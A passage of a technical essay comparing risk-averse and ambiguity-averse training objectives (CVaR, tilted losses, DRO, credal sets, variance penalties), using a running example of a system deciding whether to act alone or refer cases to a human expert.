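The result can be much worse if the original set is a neighbourhood measured by relative entropy. Suppose the designer allows every distribution within a relative entropy of 0.05 from her reference, and the system sees which of 25 types a case belongs to before deciding. Each type has a reference probability of 4%. Relative entropy weights a change in a type's error rate by how common the type is under the alternative distribution, so a distribution can give a type an error rate close to 100% and stay within the limit, provided that it also makes the type extremely rare.

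The rectangular set includes a model that combines this error rate with the ordinary probability of 4% for all 25 types at once. In that worst case the system makes a catastrophic error almost every time, so it would call the expert for every case, whatever the audit had found. Hansen and Sargent prove that this happens for any type whose reference probability is below 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 4.9%. They also show that in continuous time the enlarged set contains every alternative model their framework can represent.

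They avoid the problem by replacing the boundary around their set of models with a penalty, using a version of variational preferences that Maccheroni and colleagues had extended to choices over time. The simplest case is multiplier preferences with one reference distribution and a fixed θ. An agent with these preferences minimises the expected value of exp(cost/θ) when all the probabilities are her own estimates. A sunk cost multiplies this value by the same factor for every option, so it can't change her choice. Free information can't raise the minimum, because she could always ignore it.

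So Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objections don't apply to her, because on such choices she obeys the sure-thing principle and behaves exactly like someone who is more averse to risk. That reason doesn't help the argument from untrusted probabilities. But if she recalibrates θ whenever new data arrive, as Hansen and Sargent once proposed, she may again overturn her own plans.

### Rules chosen before deployment

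Many of these troubles arise only for an agent that chooses again after learning something. A system with a fixed policy doesn't, because its designer chose all its responses to what it sees in advance, by comparing whole policies. In the urn example, she would have it pick black, and it would still do so after detecting that the ball wasn't yellow. The policy is worth $67 whether or not the system gets this news. She has no reason to hide information from the system, and nobody can sell it a right that it will later decline to use.

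This depends on when the worst case is calculated. If the system recalculates it after seeing each input, it behaves like the agent who updates her set, and it will switch to red. Two systems with the same set of distributions and the same loss function can therefore act differently, depending on whether the worst case was calculated during training or is recalculated during use.

The objection about sunk costs survives in a fixed policy, though in a milder form. Suppose half of next month's cases are long documents and half are short. The designer knows that the system's error rates on the two kinds add up to 0.004, but not how they divide. She has to decide what the system should do with the long ones:

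| What happens to short documents | Worst-case cost per case if the system acts alone on long ones | Worst-case cost per case if the expert takes long ones |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts alone | 2.0 | 3.25 |
| They go elsewhere at no cost | 2.0 | 1.25 |

In the first row, the system should act alone on the long documents, because a high error rate on one kind of document implies a low rate on the other. In the second row, it should send them to the expert. How the system should treat a long document therefore depends on what happens to other documents, just as the agent's bet depended on what yellow would have paid. Someone minimising expected cost would decide about each kind separately.

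This is easier to defend than the bet on the urn, where the yellow ball had dropped out before the agent chose, because the short documents really will arrive and the designer will bear the losses from both short and long documents. A customer might still find it strange to be told that no human read her long document because of the short ones.

The argument about arbitrary priors applies to a fixed policy as much as to any other, because the designer has to evaluate the policy with either one distribution or several. The objection that sets of distributions don't behave like beliefs matters less for a fixed policy, which never updates its set.

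All the objections apply again if she intends to retrain the system. She will keep learning, so she may overturn her earlier plans or even turn down a free audit because she dislikes what she would do with the results. She could prevent this by deciding now how she will respond to every possible audit result. But the number of possible results grows quickly with each round of retraining, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that a Bayesian doesn't have to plan for them all, because she only has to calculate for the result she gets.

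## Two readings of a risk-averse training objective

A fixed policy avoids many of the problems of choosing again after learning something, but the designer still needs an objective to select the policy. The last premise of the case for pessimistic training is that risk-averse objectives apply maxmin or multiplier criteria to training data. This is mathematically correct, but the same objectives also suit someone who trusts her probabilities completely and merely dislikes bad outcomes, and the double-counting objection applies to her in full. A designer who justifies her objective by distrust of her probabilities therefore needs a way to tell whether the objective reflects that distrust.

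### Three training objectives

Empirical risk minimisation averages the losses on all the training examples, whereas CVaR training averages only the largest ones. With 1,000 audited cases and a level of 10%, CVaR training averages the 100 largest losses. If the system acts alone, those 100 include the one catastrophe, with a loss of 1,000, so the CVaR is 1,000/100 = 10. Calling the expert gives a loss of 2.5 in every case, and therefore a CVaR of 2.5, so the designer calls him.

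In general, the CVaR at level α equals

min over v of { v + E[max(cost − v, 0)]/α }.

The best v is the cost at which the worst fraction α of outcomes begins. For a fixed v, the formula contains only an ordinary average of the amounts by which costs exceed v, so a training algorithm can minimise it by the usual methods.

Tilted training uses every example but gives the badly handled ones more weight. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, minimise

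(1/t) log( (1/N) Σ exp(t × lossᵢ) ).

This is the entropic risk from robust control, with t = 1/θ and the training data as the reference distribution. It approaches the ordinary average loss as t approaches zero and the largest loss as t grows. In the running example, t = 1/500 gives 3.2, as before.

DRO, as before, minimises the worst expected loss over an ambiguity set.

This pessimism makes little difference if every decision leads to one of only two possible losses. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, a 2016 paper, proves that when an error has a loss of 1 and a correct answer a loss of 0, minimising the worst case over a common family of ambiguity sets amounts to minimising the average. The worst case rises with the error rate, so the system with fewer errors does better on both objectives. The result doesn't apply to the running example, because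 a referral has a loss between the other two. It usually doesn't apply to neural networks either, because they train on smoother losses than a count of errors.

### One formula for risk and distrust

Suppose an opponent can reweight the 1,000 audited cases but can't raise any case's weight above 1/α times its original value. With α = 10%, the limit is 1/100 per case. The opponent does the most harm by giving that weight to each of the 100 cases with the highest loss and none to the rest. The expected loss is then the average over those 100 cases, which is the CVaR. So CVaR training is DRO with an ambiguity set made up of all the reweightings within this limit.

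The same holds for every coherent risk measure, meaning one that satisfies four conditions:

- Adding a fixed amount to every cost adds the same amount to the measure.
- Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the measure by that number.
- Raising costs never lowers the measure.
- The measure of a mixture of two options is never higher than the same mixture of their separate measures.

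Kuhn and colleagues credit Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath with showing that, given a technical continuity condition, any coherent risk measure is a worst-case expected cost over some set of distributions. The conditions that define coherence closely resemble those that Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms place on a maxmin agent. It follows, as Breuer and Csiszár (2013) explain in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, that someone who ranks portfolios by a coherent risk measure has maxmin preferences, and that anyone with maxmin preferences acts as if minimising such a measure. Entropic risk isn't coherent, because doubling every cost can more than double it, but it equals a worst-case expected cost with a penalty, as the derivation for multiplier preferences showed.

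The CVaR of 10 therefore has two explanations. The designer may trust the error rate of 0.001 and care only about the worst 10% of cases, or she may be neutral about risk but fear that the rate is as high as 0.01. Both explanations give the same objective, so they lead to the same trained system.

The two readings need different defences, however. If the designer trusts the estimated rate, CVaR makes her choose between always acting and always referring as if one catastrophe were as bad as 4,000 referrals, although she said 400. If she distrusts the estimate, the objective is justified only if she finds a rate of 0.01 believable. Breuer and Csiszár note that CVaR's ambiguity set contains distributions too far from the estimate to be plausibly explained by estimation error. Her audit supports their point, since with a rate of 0.01, an audit of 1,000 cases would find at most one error, as hers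 did, only about 0.05% of the time.

Distrust of the data need not lead to pessimism. If the auditors might have recorded the one catastrophe by mistake, the designer has a reason to give it less weight. Li and colleagues use a negative t to reduce the influence of outliers. At t = −1/500, the loss from acting alone is 0.43 instead of 3.2. In *Risk-Averse Optimization Under Distributional Uncertainty with Rockafellian Relaxation*, Antil, Bustos and colleagues (2026) warn that DRO can be poorly suited to contaminated data, and they combine it with a method that looks for favourable distributions. So a designer who justifies a positive t by saying she distrusts her data also has to say what she thinks is wrong with it.

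How people construct the set can hint at what they have in mind. *Numerical Methods for Convex Multistage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) notes that the sets behind risk measures contain only distributions that give zero probability to anything that has zero probability under the reference. DRO sets need not have this limit. For example, a set based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, can include distributions that give weight to cases that resemble the audited ones without matching any of them.

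When the set is small, though, distrust of the model can lead to almost the same objective as a dislike of variable costs. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) show that the worst-case cost is then approximately the expected cost plus a penalty for the spread of costs under the reference distribution. For sets based on relative entropy and similar measures, the spread is the standard deviation. For sets based on total variation, which limits how much probability can move but not where it goes, the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest cost. They interpret the penalty as a measure of how fragile a decision is when the model is wrong, but an investor who trusted her model could use the same penalty because she disliked volatility.

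### What happens as evidence grows

More evidence should reduce distrust of an estimate, but it shouldn't change how much someone dislikes a known risk. Suppose the auditors check 1,000,000 cases instead of 1,000 and find 1,000 errors. The observed rate is still 0.001, but the designer now knows the true rate much more precisely.

| Criterion for acting alone | 1 error in 1,000 cases | 1,000 errors in 1,000,000 cases |
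|---|---|---|
| Average cost in the audit | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Maxmin with the 95% upper bound | 4.7 | 1.05 |
| Smooth criterion with β = 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| CVaR at 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Multiplier criterion with θ = 500 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With the larger audit, the system acts alone under the maxmin and smooth criteria. Under CVaR and the multiplier criterion, it still calls the expert, which costs 2.5 per case, although the designer can now be almost certain that acting alone would cost about 1.0. If she keeps α and θ fixed, these two criteria behave like risk aversion.

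The designer could make CVaR express distrust by changing α whenever she gets more data. To match the maxmin figures, she would need a level of about 21% for the small audit and 95% for the large one. Recalibrating θ with a detection error probability has a similar effect. DRO also needs this kind of adjustment. Kuhn and colleagues explain that, as data accumulate, DRO approaches ordinary expected-cost minimisation under the true distribution if the reference converges to the truth and the set shrinks towards the reference. A fixed relative-entropy limit of about 0.001 gives a worst-case cost of 2.7 with either audit. If the designer divides the limit by 1,000 when the audit grows a thousandfold, the worst-case cost falls to about 1.04.

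A defender of fixed settings could reply that even a large audit leaves some doubt. A million cases from last month provide little reassurance if next month's cases may be harder. This is a good reply, but it changes the reason for choosing a particular α or θ. The designer would have to base her choice on how much the cases could change, and could no longer justify it by saying that her audit was small.

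### Spread between cases and between error rates

Risk and ambiguity also differ in how they add up over many cases. Over 1,000,000 independent cases, a known error rate of 0.001 produces about 1,000 errors, give or take 32, because bad luck on some cases largely cancels good luck on others. Uncertainty about the rate doesn't cancel, because every case shares the same rate. The two-sided 95% confidence interval from the small audit corresponds to a range of roughly 25 to 5,600 errors.

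An objective applied to the loss on each case separately can't distinguish these two kinds of spread. Suppose one system has a known error rate of 0.001, and another has a rate that is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002. Each has a 0.001 chance of a catastrophe on any single case, so each has a CVaR of 10. Over a million cases, the first system's total loss will be about 1,000,000, give or take 32,000, while the second's will be either zero or about 2,000,000.

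The designer could instead take the CVaR of the average cost over the next million cases. At a level of 10%, this is about 1.06 for the system with the known rate and 2.1 for the other. With her own beliefs after the small audit, it is about 5.1. The worst 10% now consists mostly of unfavourable error rates, so the objective applies the extra caution to her uncertainty about the rate, though this doesn't show that the caution is rational.

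Applying CVaR to individual cases can also have a side effect that neither attitude seems to justify. Suppose a large audit shows that 90% of cases are easy, with an error rate of 0.0001, and 10% are hard, with a rate of 0.0091. The overall rate is still 0.001.

| Policy | Expected cost | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone on every case | 1.0 | 10 |
| Refer only the hard cases | 0.34 | 3.4 |
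| Refer every case | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Referring every case to the expert gives a lower CVaR than referring only the hard ones, even though its expected loss is more than seven times as high. Once a tenth of the cases are referred, referrals make up nearly all of the worst 10% of outcomes. Referring the rest adds almost nothing to the CVaR, while preventing the few remaining catastrophes lowers it.

### Separate settings for risk and ambiguity

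A designer who wants to control both attitudes needs two settings. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with both. The paper begins with a problem with using CVaR as the loss for a network that predicts probabilities. Ordinary training uses a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the network gives the true probabilities. Löhr and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the true probabilities no longer minimise the CVaR objective if some outcomes have losses above the threshold v and others below it.

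Their proof works by moving the prediction slightly away from the truth, towards the outcomes with losses above v. This reduces the average loss on those outcomes. It may increase the losses on the others, but if the move is small enough, those losses stay below v and don't affect the objective.

They illustrate this with the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. The true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and v is 0.5. An accurate prediction has a loss of 0.22 if the likely outcome occurs and 1.61 if the unlikely one does. Shifting probability to the unlikely outcome reduces the 1.61, and the objective adds no penalty for this until the loss on the likely outcome reaches 0.5. The best prediction under this objective is therefore about 0.61 and 0.39.

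It is also the best prediction for every true probability above 0.61. If the designer trained a network this way, with the same threshold, to predict catastrophes, the network would predict 39% whether the true probability was 10% or 0.1%. She could no longer compare its predictions with her break-even rate of 1 in 400. This distortion doesn't correct for ignorance, because the proof takes the true probabilities as known.

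In their own method, Löhr and colleagues train the network normally and add the pessimism at prediction time. For each new case, they collect the training examples that the network represents in a similar way. They then form a credal set, an ambiguity set for that case alone, from every distribution that fits those examples nearly as well as the best-fitting one. If there are few similar examples, many distributions fit them almost equally well, so the set is large. The decision rule minimises the average amount by which the loss exceeds v, under the worst distribution in the set.

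The CVaR level determines v, and so the aversion to risk. A separate plausibility level determines the size of the set, and so the aversion to ambiguity. The running example shows how the two combine, with the 95% upper bound as a simple substitute for their credal set:

| Cases that count | Observed rate trusted | Upper bound, 1,000 cases | Upper bound, 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 4.7 | 1.05 |
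| Worst 10% | 10 | 47 | 10.5 |

More evidence removes almost all of the extra cost due to ambiguity and leaves the extra cost due to risk aversion untouched.

Löhr and colleagues tested the method in a simulated hospital triage. Patients are healthy or have flu or sepsis, and the system can send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending a septic patient home has a cost of 20, while appropriate care has a cost of at most 2. Only about 6 of the 120 septic patients in the training data have an unusual presentation. Ordinary training, followed by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, had a CVaR of 10.2 and a mean cost of 1.63. The new method reduced the CVaR to 6.7 and raised the mean cost to 1.97. Applying the CVaR rule to the network's best estimate, without a credal set, also reduced the CVaR, but the mean cost was roughly three times as high because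 nearly everyone was sent to intensive care.

They also varied the number of unusual septic patients in the training data. SQwash, which trains on the worst fraction of each small batch of examples, prevented catastrophic decisions as long as the data contained some of these patients. When there were none, it did as badly as ordinary training. The new method's CVaR stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 throughout. With 30 unusual patients, ordinary training had improved to 7.4, so the new method's advantage was smaller. The advantage of protection against ambiguity should shrink in this way as data accumulate.

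In a second simulation, a car can take a short route through three hazardous squares or a long detour. Each hazardous square has a 10% chance of causing a crash, so about 27% of trips on the short route end in a crash. An agent that minimised CVaR using its best estimates took the short route while it had few observations, because it had recorded no crashes and estimated the crash probability as zero. The agent with credal sets always took the detour and never crashed. After one crash-free observation of a square, its set still included crash probabilities of up to 85%.

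This shows the value of the credal sets, but not of CVaR. The short route has an expected reward of 20.4, compared with 14 for the detour. If those rewards already include the designer's attitude to risk, the detour is a mistake once the hazard is well understood. An agent that used credal sets but maximised worst-case expected reward would avoid the short route at first and switch to it after enough observations. Löhr and colleagues did not include such an agent in the comparison.

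A low CVaR can also be a misleading measure of success. In one set of tests on medical images, giving every diagnosis the same probability produced a low CVaR, because such predictions are never confidently wrong. The average loss was high, as expected from predictions that contain no information.

### Pessimism in training or at the decision

Löhr and colleagues' results favour keeping a network's probabilities accurate and applying any pessimism when the system uses them. The designer can then change how cautious she is, or how bad she considers each outcome, without retraining the network, and other people can apply their own judgments of the outcomes to the same predictions.

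How much caution a designer needs depends on how well calibrated the network's predictions are. When a calibrated network gives a 1% probability of catastrophe, catastrophes occur in 1% of those cases. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) derives the decision rule with the best worst case for someone who knows only that a forecaster meets some calibration guarantee. With full calibration, the rule is to act as if the forecast were correct. Weaker guarantees can require more caution, but under some of them acting on the forecast is still best. So a designer who can check calibration on new cases may need no extra pessimism, at least as long as later cases are similar.

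Some methods apply CVaR to the outputs of an already trained model. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) does so for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, use a model's predictions to choose actions and a separate set of calibration data to check the result. They bound the CVaR by its estimate on the calibration data plus a safety margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration cases. The CVaR expresses the aversion to risk, and the margin is a separate term that protects against limited data.

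The method was tested on aiming a radio beam, using 12,000 calibration cases. It kept the CVaR at the 20% level below its target in all 500 repetitions of the test, while a comparison method exceeded the target in 53.4% of them. That failure is not very surprising, because the comparison method controls a quantile of the loss, not the average loss beyond it, which is the CVaR. The more useful result is that a model with inaccurate physical parameters could still meet the target after calibration.

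Pessimism at decision time has its own drawback when the system calculates a separate worst case for each input. In the earlier example with equal numbers of long and short documents, acting alone on everything was certain to have an expected cost of 2.0, because the two error rates add up to 0.004. A system that considers each kind of document separately has to allow for a cost of 4.0 on both, so it refers everything at a cost of 2.5. The same problem appears in the driving simulation of Löhr and colleagues. Every ordinary square on the detour had 1,000 crash-free observations, but the small remaining doubts about 25 squares added up to a worst-case crash probability of 4.6%.

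A decision rule also can't supply distinctions that the network never learned. Suppose a network can't distinguish the easy 90% of cases from the hard 10%. The lowest expected cost the designer can achieve with any rule is then 1.0, by letting the system act on every case. If the network could distinguish them, she could refer only the hard cases and reduce the cost to 0.34. Giving more weight to badly handled examples during training might teach the network the difference, and Li and colleagues found that tilted training helped with rare classes in particular. The designer doesn't need risk aversion or distrust to justify this weighting, because she can judge whether it helped by the average cost on fresh cases.

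## Pessimism about error rates estimated from few cases

If the audited cases are a fair sample of those the system will meet, the designer's error rate is uncertain only because it rests on one error in 1,000 cases. Pessimism ought to handle this kind of uncertainty best, because statisticians know how to measure it and it shrinks as more cases are audited.

### A penalty for variance

One way to make pessimism fade is to use an ambiguity set that shrinks as data accumulate. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, let an opponent reweight the n training examples within a limit. If example i gets the weight pᵢ instead of 1/n, the limit is

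Σ (npᵢ − 1)² ≤ 2ρ,

where the designer chooses ρ. For a fixed ρ the set shrinks as n grows, because the total stays the same while the number of examples increases.

The worst case over this set has a simple form. Let zᵢ be the loss on example i, z̄ the average loss and s² the variance of the losses.

1. Write pᵢ = 1/n + uᵢ. The changes uᵢ add up to zero, so the expected cost is z̄ + Σ uᵢ(zᵢ − z̄).
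2. The limit says that Σ uᵢ² is at most 2ρ/n². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the amount added to z̄ is then at most s√(2ρ/n).
3. The opponent reaches this maximum by making each uᵢ proportional to zᵢ − z̄, as long as no weight becomes negative.

The worst-case cost is therefore z̄ + s√(2ρ/n), the average plus a multiple of its standard error. Setting √(2ρ) to 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound when sampling errors follow a normal distribution. In the designer's audit, s is about 31.6 and the standard error is about 1.0, so acting alone has a worst-case cost of 2.6. She calls the expert because that costs slightly less, at 2.5.

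Two other researchers, Maurer and Pontil, had already proposed adding such a penalty directly. Duchi and Namkoong preferred the ambiguity set because the penalised average can have several local minima even when the original loss is convex, which makes it hard to minimise. The worst case over a set stays convex. (For a neural network the loss isn't convex in the first place.)

The ambiguity set also avoids penalizing an expert for charging less. Suppose an expert charges 2.5 per case but waives his fee in one of the 1,000 cases. His average cost falls to 2.4975, but the variance penalty adds 0.0041, so the plain formula ranks him below an expert who always charges 2.5. With the ambiguity set, the opponent can at most ignore the free case, so his worst-case cost is 2.5, the same as the other expert's.

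In three experiments, Duchi and Namkoong found that their method did better than empirical risk minimisation on harder problems with more variable losses. In classification, it performed better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones.

### Why the penalty fails for rare errors

The exact 95% bound for one error in 1,000 cases gives a worst-case cost of 4.7, compared with 2.6 from the variance penalty. The penalty is too small because it estimates uncertainty from the same single error that produced the average, and because it treats that uncertainty as symmetric. If the true error rate were 0.003, about 20% of such audits would find no more than one error. In those audits, the penalised cost would be 2.6 or less, below the true cost of 3.0, so the estimate would be too low about four times as often as the nominal 5%.

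The problem is worse when an audit finds no errors, which happens about 37% of the time if the true rate is 0.001. The estimated variance is then zero, so the penalised cost of acting alone is zero whatever ρ the designer chose, as it was with the multiplier criterion. The exact bound would instead be 3.0.

The approximation also makes her decision more fragile. With the variance penalty, she calls the expert only if the confidence level is above about 93%, compared with 71% under the exact bound.

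Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee for finite samples includes a further term, proportional to the range of possible costs divided by the number of cases. That ratio is 1,000/1,000 here, so the term isn't negligible. With the constants in their theorem, it would add about 170 to the cost of a single policy at 95% confidence, though those constants are meant for proofs rather than for running a system.

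With 1,000 errors in 1,000,000 cases, the penalty and the exact bound both give 1.05. The penalty becomes accurate as the number of errors grows, so a data set with millions of examples can still be too small if it contains only a few of the failures that matter.

### Does shrinking pessimism lead to better decisions?

In *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, Lam (2021) proved that pessimism generally doesn't improve on empirical optimization in large samples. He measured a decision by its optimality gap, the difference between its true expected cost and that of the best possible decision. The gap is random because it depends on the sampled data.

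A forecasting problem shows how the proof works. Suppose the designer has 1,000,000 audited cases, wants to forecast the average cost per case, and counts the squared error of her forecast as the loss. The average in the audit misses the truth by a random error e, with a standard deviation of about 0.032. If she adds 0.03 to be safe, her squared error becomes

(e + 0.03)² = e² + 0.06e + 0.0009.

Errors of a given size are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the middle term adds variation but no average benefit. The last term is always a loss. Her mean squared error rises from about 0.0010 to 0.0019, and the extra variation makes the adjustment even less attractive to someone who dislikes risk.

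Lam extended this reasoning to any method that adds an adjustment which shrinks to zero as data accumulate. An adjustment that shrinks faster than the sampling error makes no difference to leading order, while one that shrinks more slowly dominates the gap and makes it larger. If both shrink at the same rate, the result is the same as in the example. Empirical risk minimisation is therefore at least as good under second-order stochastic dominance, which means that its average gap is no higher even after applying any increasing function that gives extra weight to large gaps. The theorem covers common forms of regularisation, including ridge regression, and DRO with several kinds of ambiguity set.

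Ridge regression seems to be a counterexample, since a well-chosen penalty provably reduces its expected error. Lam replies that this improvement is of order 1/n², while the gap is of order 1/n.

Lam also answers people who value DRO because it makes losses less variable. Earlier work by Gotoh, Kim and Lim had shown that a little pessimism can reduce the variance of losses considerably while barely raising their average. Lam thinks the loss function should already include any attitude to risk. This is the same double-counting objection as before, though Lam's subject is statistics rather than rational choice.

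The theorem assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, that the solution responds smoothly to the data, and that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow. Lam lists small samples, high-dimensional problems and losses that are not smooth enough among the situations where other methods can do better. Duchi and Namkoong constructed an example of the last kind, which they call "somewhat contrived", where their method approaches the lowest achievable expected loss much faster than empirical risk minimisation. Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so the theorem has little bearing on them.

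It doesn't settle the designer's choice either, because she has a small sample and only two options. But her problem is simple enough to calculate directly. The table gives the average extra cost per case of four rules, compared with knowing the true error rate:

| Rule | Acts alone if 1,000 cases show | Extra cost, true rate 0.001 | Extra cost, true rate 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost in the audit | At most 2 errors | 0.12 | 0.36 |
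| Bayesian, uniform prior | At most 1 error | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Variance penalty, 95% | No errors | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Exact 95% bound | Never | 1.50 | 0 |

More pessimism exchanges one kind of mistake for another. The rule with the exact bound makes the same choice whatever the audit finds, since even a clean result gives 3.0. If these were the only two possible rates, this rule would have the lowest average extra cost of the four only for someone who was at least 95% sure, before the audit, that the true rate was 0.004. To choose between the rules, a designer therefore has to judge how probable the rates are, although a worst-case rule was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

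### Cost estimates that are rarely too low

A different theorem seems to recommend pessimism. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, asked how to estimate a decision's expected cost without often estimating too low. In large samples, the plain average of the observed costs is too low about half the time. They required that, whatever the true distribution, the chance of an underestimate fall at least as fast as exp(−rn), where n is the number of cases and r is a chosen rate.

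Adding a huge amount to every estimate would satisfy this requirement, so they looked for the lowest estimate that does. For a finite number of possible outcomes, independent cases and estimates that vary continuously with the observed frequencies, they proved that a single formula is best. It is the worst-case expected cost over all distributions p for which

Σ p̂ᵢ log(p̂ᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ r,

where p̂ is the observed distribution. This is DRO with relative entropy, although nothing in the requirement mentioned an ambiguity set. The guarantee also covers the decision with the lowest estimate, even though picking the best-looking option makes underestimates more likely.

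The order of the two distributions is the reverse of the one in multiplier preferences. That repairs one of the faults of relative entropy, because the set now includes distributions that give some probability to outcomes the auditors never saw. Suppose the designer sets r to log(20)/1,000, or about 0.003, so that exp(−rn) is 5% for her audit:

| Method | No errors in 1,000 | One error in 1,000 |
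|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty, 95% | 0 | 2.6 |
| Relative entropy, usual order | 0 | 4.3 |
| Relative entropy, order of Van Parys and colleagues | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Exact 95% bound | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The reversed order matches the exact bound when an audit finds no errors and is somewhat more cautious than that bound when it finds one. It can still cover only outcomes that the designer has listed in advance.

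The theorem describes how fast the chance of an underestimate falls as cases accumulate, not its value after 1,000 cases. Van Parys and colleagues also give a guarantee for finite samples, but its bound is exp(−rn) multiplied by (n + 1)^d, where d is the number of possible outcomes. To get this bound down to 5% with two outcomes, the designer would have to enlarge the set until acting alone had a worst-case cost of about 21.

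If r is fixed, the set also never shrinks as cases are added. With 1,000,000 cases, the theorem's exponential factor would be exp(−3,000), and hardly anyone needs that much protection against an underestimate.

Bennouna and Van Parys (2021), in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, showed that this follows from the requirement itself, even when the formula can depend on the number of cases. If the chance of an underestimate must fall exponentially, the best estimate uses the fixed relative-entropy set and never converges to the true cost. If the chance must fall even faster, the best estimate is the highest cost possible under any distribution. If the chance must approach zero but can fall more slowly than exponentially, the best estimate is the average plus a variance penalty, which converges to the true cost.

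The variance penalty can be optimal even though it does badly in the designer's audit, because these results concern large samples. The chance of a clean audit falls exponentially with the number of cases, so it eventually becomes too small to violate a requirement that tightens more slowly. But after 1,000 cases at an error rate of 0.001, that chance is still 37%.

Van Parys and colleagues' result is compatible with Lam's, because they judge an estimate by whether it is high enough, while he judges a decision by its true cost. An insurer who has promised to cover the system's losses may reasonably want an estimate that is seldom too low. But adding the same amount to the estimate for every option would protect him without changing which option looks best. Lam also makes this distinction, and accepts that a reliable upper estimate can be useful when the stakes are high. The designer could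 give the insurer a pessimistic estimate and still choose by expected cost.

### Smooth ambiguity with a prior over distributions

Bariletto and Ho train with smooth ambiguity preferences instead of drawing a boundary around the data. These preferences average a curved function of expected loss over beliefs about the true distribution. The beliefs come from a Dirichlet process, a prior over whole distributions. Its two settings are a best guess p₀, made before seeing any data, and α, the number of cases that guess counts for. After n cases, the average belief gives weight α/(α + n) to the guess and n/(α + n) to the data.

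The designer's uniform prior corresponds to an error rate of one half in p₀ and an α of 2, and her memory of earlier systems corresponds to a rate of 0.01 and an α of 300. With only two possible outcomes, Bariletto and Ho's method therefore gives the smooth criterion she used before. The method is more useful when the data are complicated and she can't summarise her doubts in a single rate.

Bariletto and Ho show that these beliefs can look like caution even without ambiguity aversion. In linear regression with squared error, if p₀ makes all the variables independent and standard normal, minimising the plain expected loss is the same as ridge regression with a penalty of strength α/n. Another choice of p₀ gives LASSO, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero. A designer who adds one of these penalties may just be averaging over her uncertainty, as any Bayesian would.

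Bariletto and Ho prove that, with a curved function φ, the criterion for a fixed policy converges to φ applied to the policy's true expected loss as data accumulate, so the pessimism disappears. For the exponential φ with setting β, the added penalty is roughly s²/(2βn) in large samples. This penalty shrinks faster than the sampling error, so it should make no difference to leading order where Lam's assumptions hold.

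Their bound for finite samples is less reassuring when catastrophes are rare. It limits how far the criterion can be from its target, for any policy, to the sum of three terms: the error in the observed average losses, the influence of p₀, and, for the exponential φ, K²/(2β), where K is the highest possible loss. The last term doesn't shrink with more data unless the designer also raises β. With K = 1,000 and β = 2, it is 250,000, so the bound is uninformative because losses can't exceed 1,000.

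Bariletto and Ho report that their method made standard learning methods more accurate and more stable on new data, in tests with simulated and real data. This is compatible with Lam's theorem, since they focused mainly on small samples and complicated data. But an improvement over empirical risk minimisation could come from the prior as well as from φ, and only an improvement from φ would be evidence for ambiguity aversion.

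### When distrust leaves the estimate alone

Even someone who doubts her statistical model may have no reason to change her estimate. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) studies researchers who estimate a quantity from data that may not follow their model. The researchers have multiplier preferences, so an opponent can change the distribution of the data at a penalty. The researchers can also restrict the opponent, for example by requiring certain averages in the data to match the model.

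Without such restrictions, they found that maximum likelihood remains optimal in large samples when the loss is squared error. Maximum likelihood picks the value that makes the observed data most probable, which for the designer's audit is the observed rate of 0.001. The result still holds if the researcher restricts only the means of those averages. If the researcher also restricts the averages' variability, the best estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate plus a linear correction.

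A short calculation makes the first result plausible. Suppose an estimate's error is normally distributed with mean b and variance s². The multiplier criterion for its squared error is

b²θ/(θ − 2s²) − (θ/2) log(1 − 2s²/θ),

as long as θ is greater than 2s². Only the first term depends on b, and it is lowest at b = 0. More pessimism means a smaller θ, which makes any given bias more costly. The researcher should expect larger errors than her model predicts, but she has no reason to shift her estimate in either direction.

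Economists often specify a complete model but, because they distrust it, base their estimates on only a few of its implications. Andrews and colleagues conclude that this wastes information unless the economists are extremely averse to misspecification. According to Andrews and colleagues, independent work by Adusumilli (2026) also finds that the rules that are best under the model remain best when the researcher doubts it. His results cover other symmetric losses and the problem of using data to choose a treatment, which resembles the choice between acting alone and calling the expert.

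These results differ from the running example, where a θ of 500 made the designer call the expert, because the opponent can change different things. In the running example, he raises the chance of a future catastrophe. In the work of Andrews and colleagues, he tampers with the data behind the estimate, while the quantity the researcher wants to know stays the same. If the designer doubts her audit because its errors may not have been independent, the second opponent fits her worry better and gives her much less reason for pessimism.

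### The value of more audits

The most direct remedy for having too few cases is to collect more. If the observed error rate stays at 0.001, the worst-case cost of acting alone falls as follows:

| Audit | Variance penalty, 95% | Exact 95% bound | Maxmin decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 error in 1,000 | 2.6 | 4.7 | Call the expert |
| 2 errors in 2,000 | 2.2 | 3.1 | Call the expert |
| 4 errors in 4,000 | 1.8 | 2.3 | Let the system act |
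| 10 errors in 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.7 | Let the system act |

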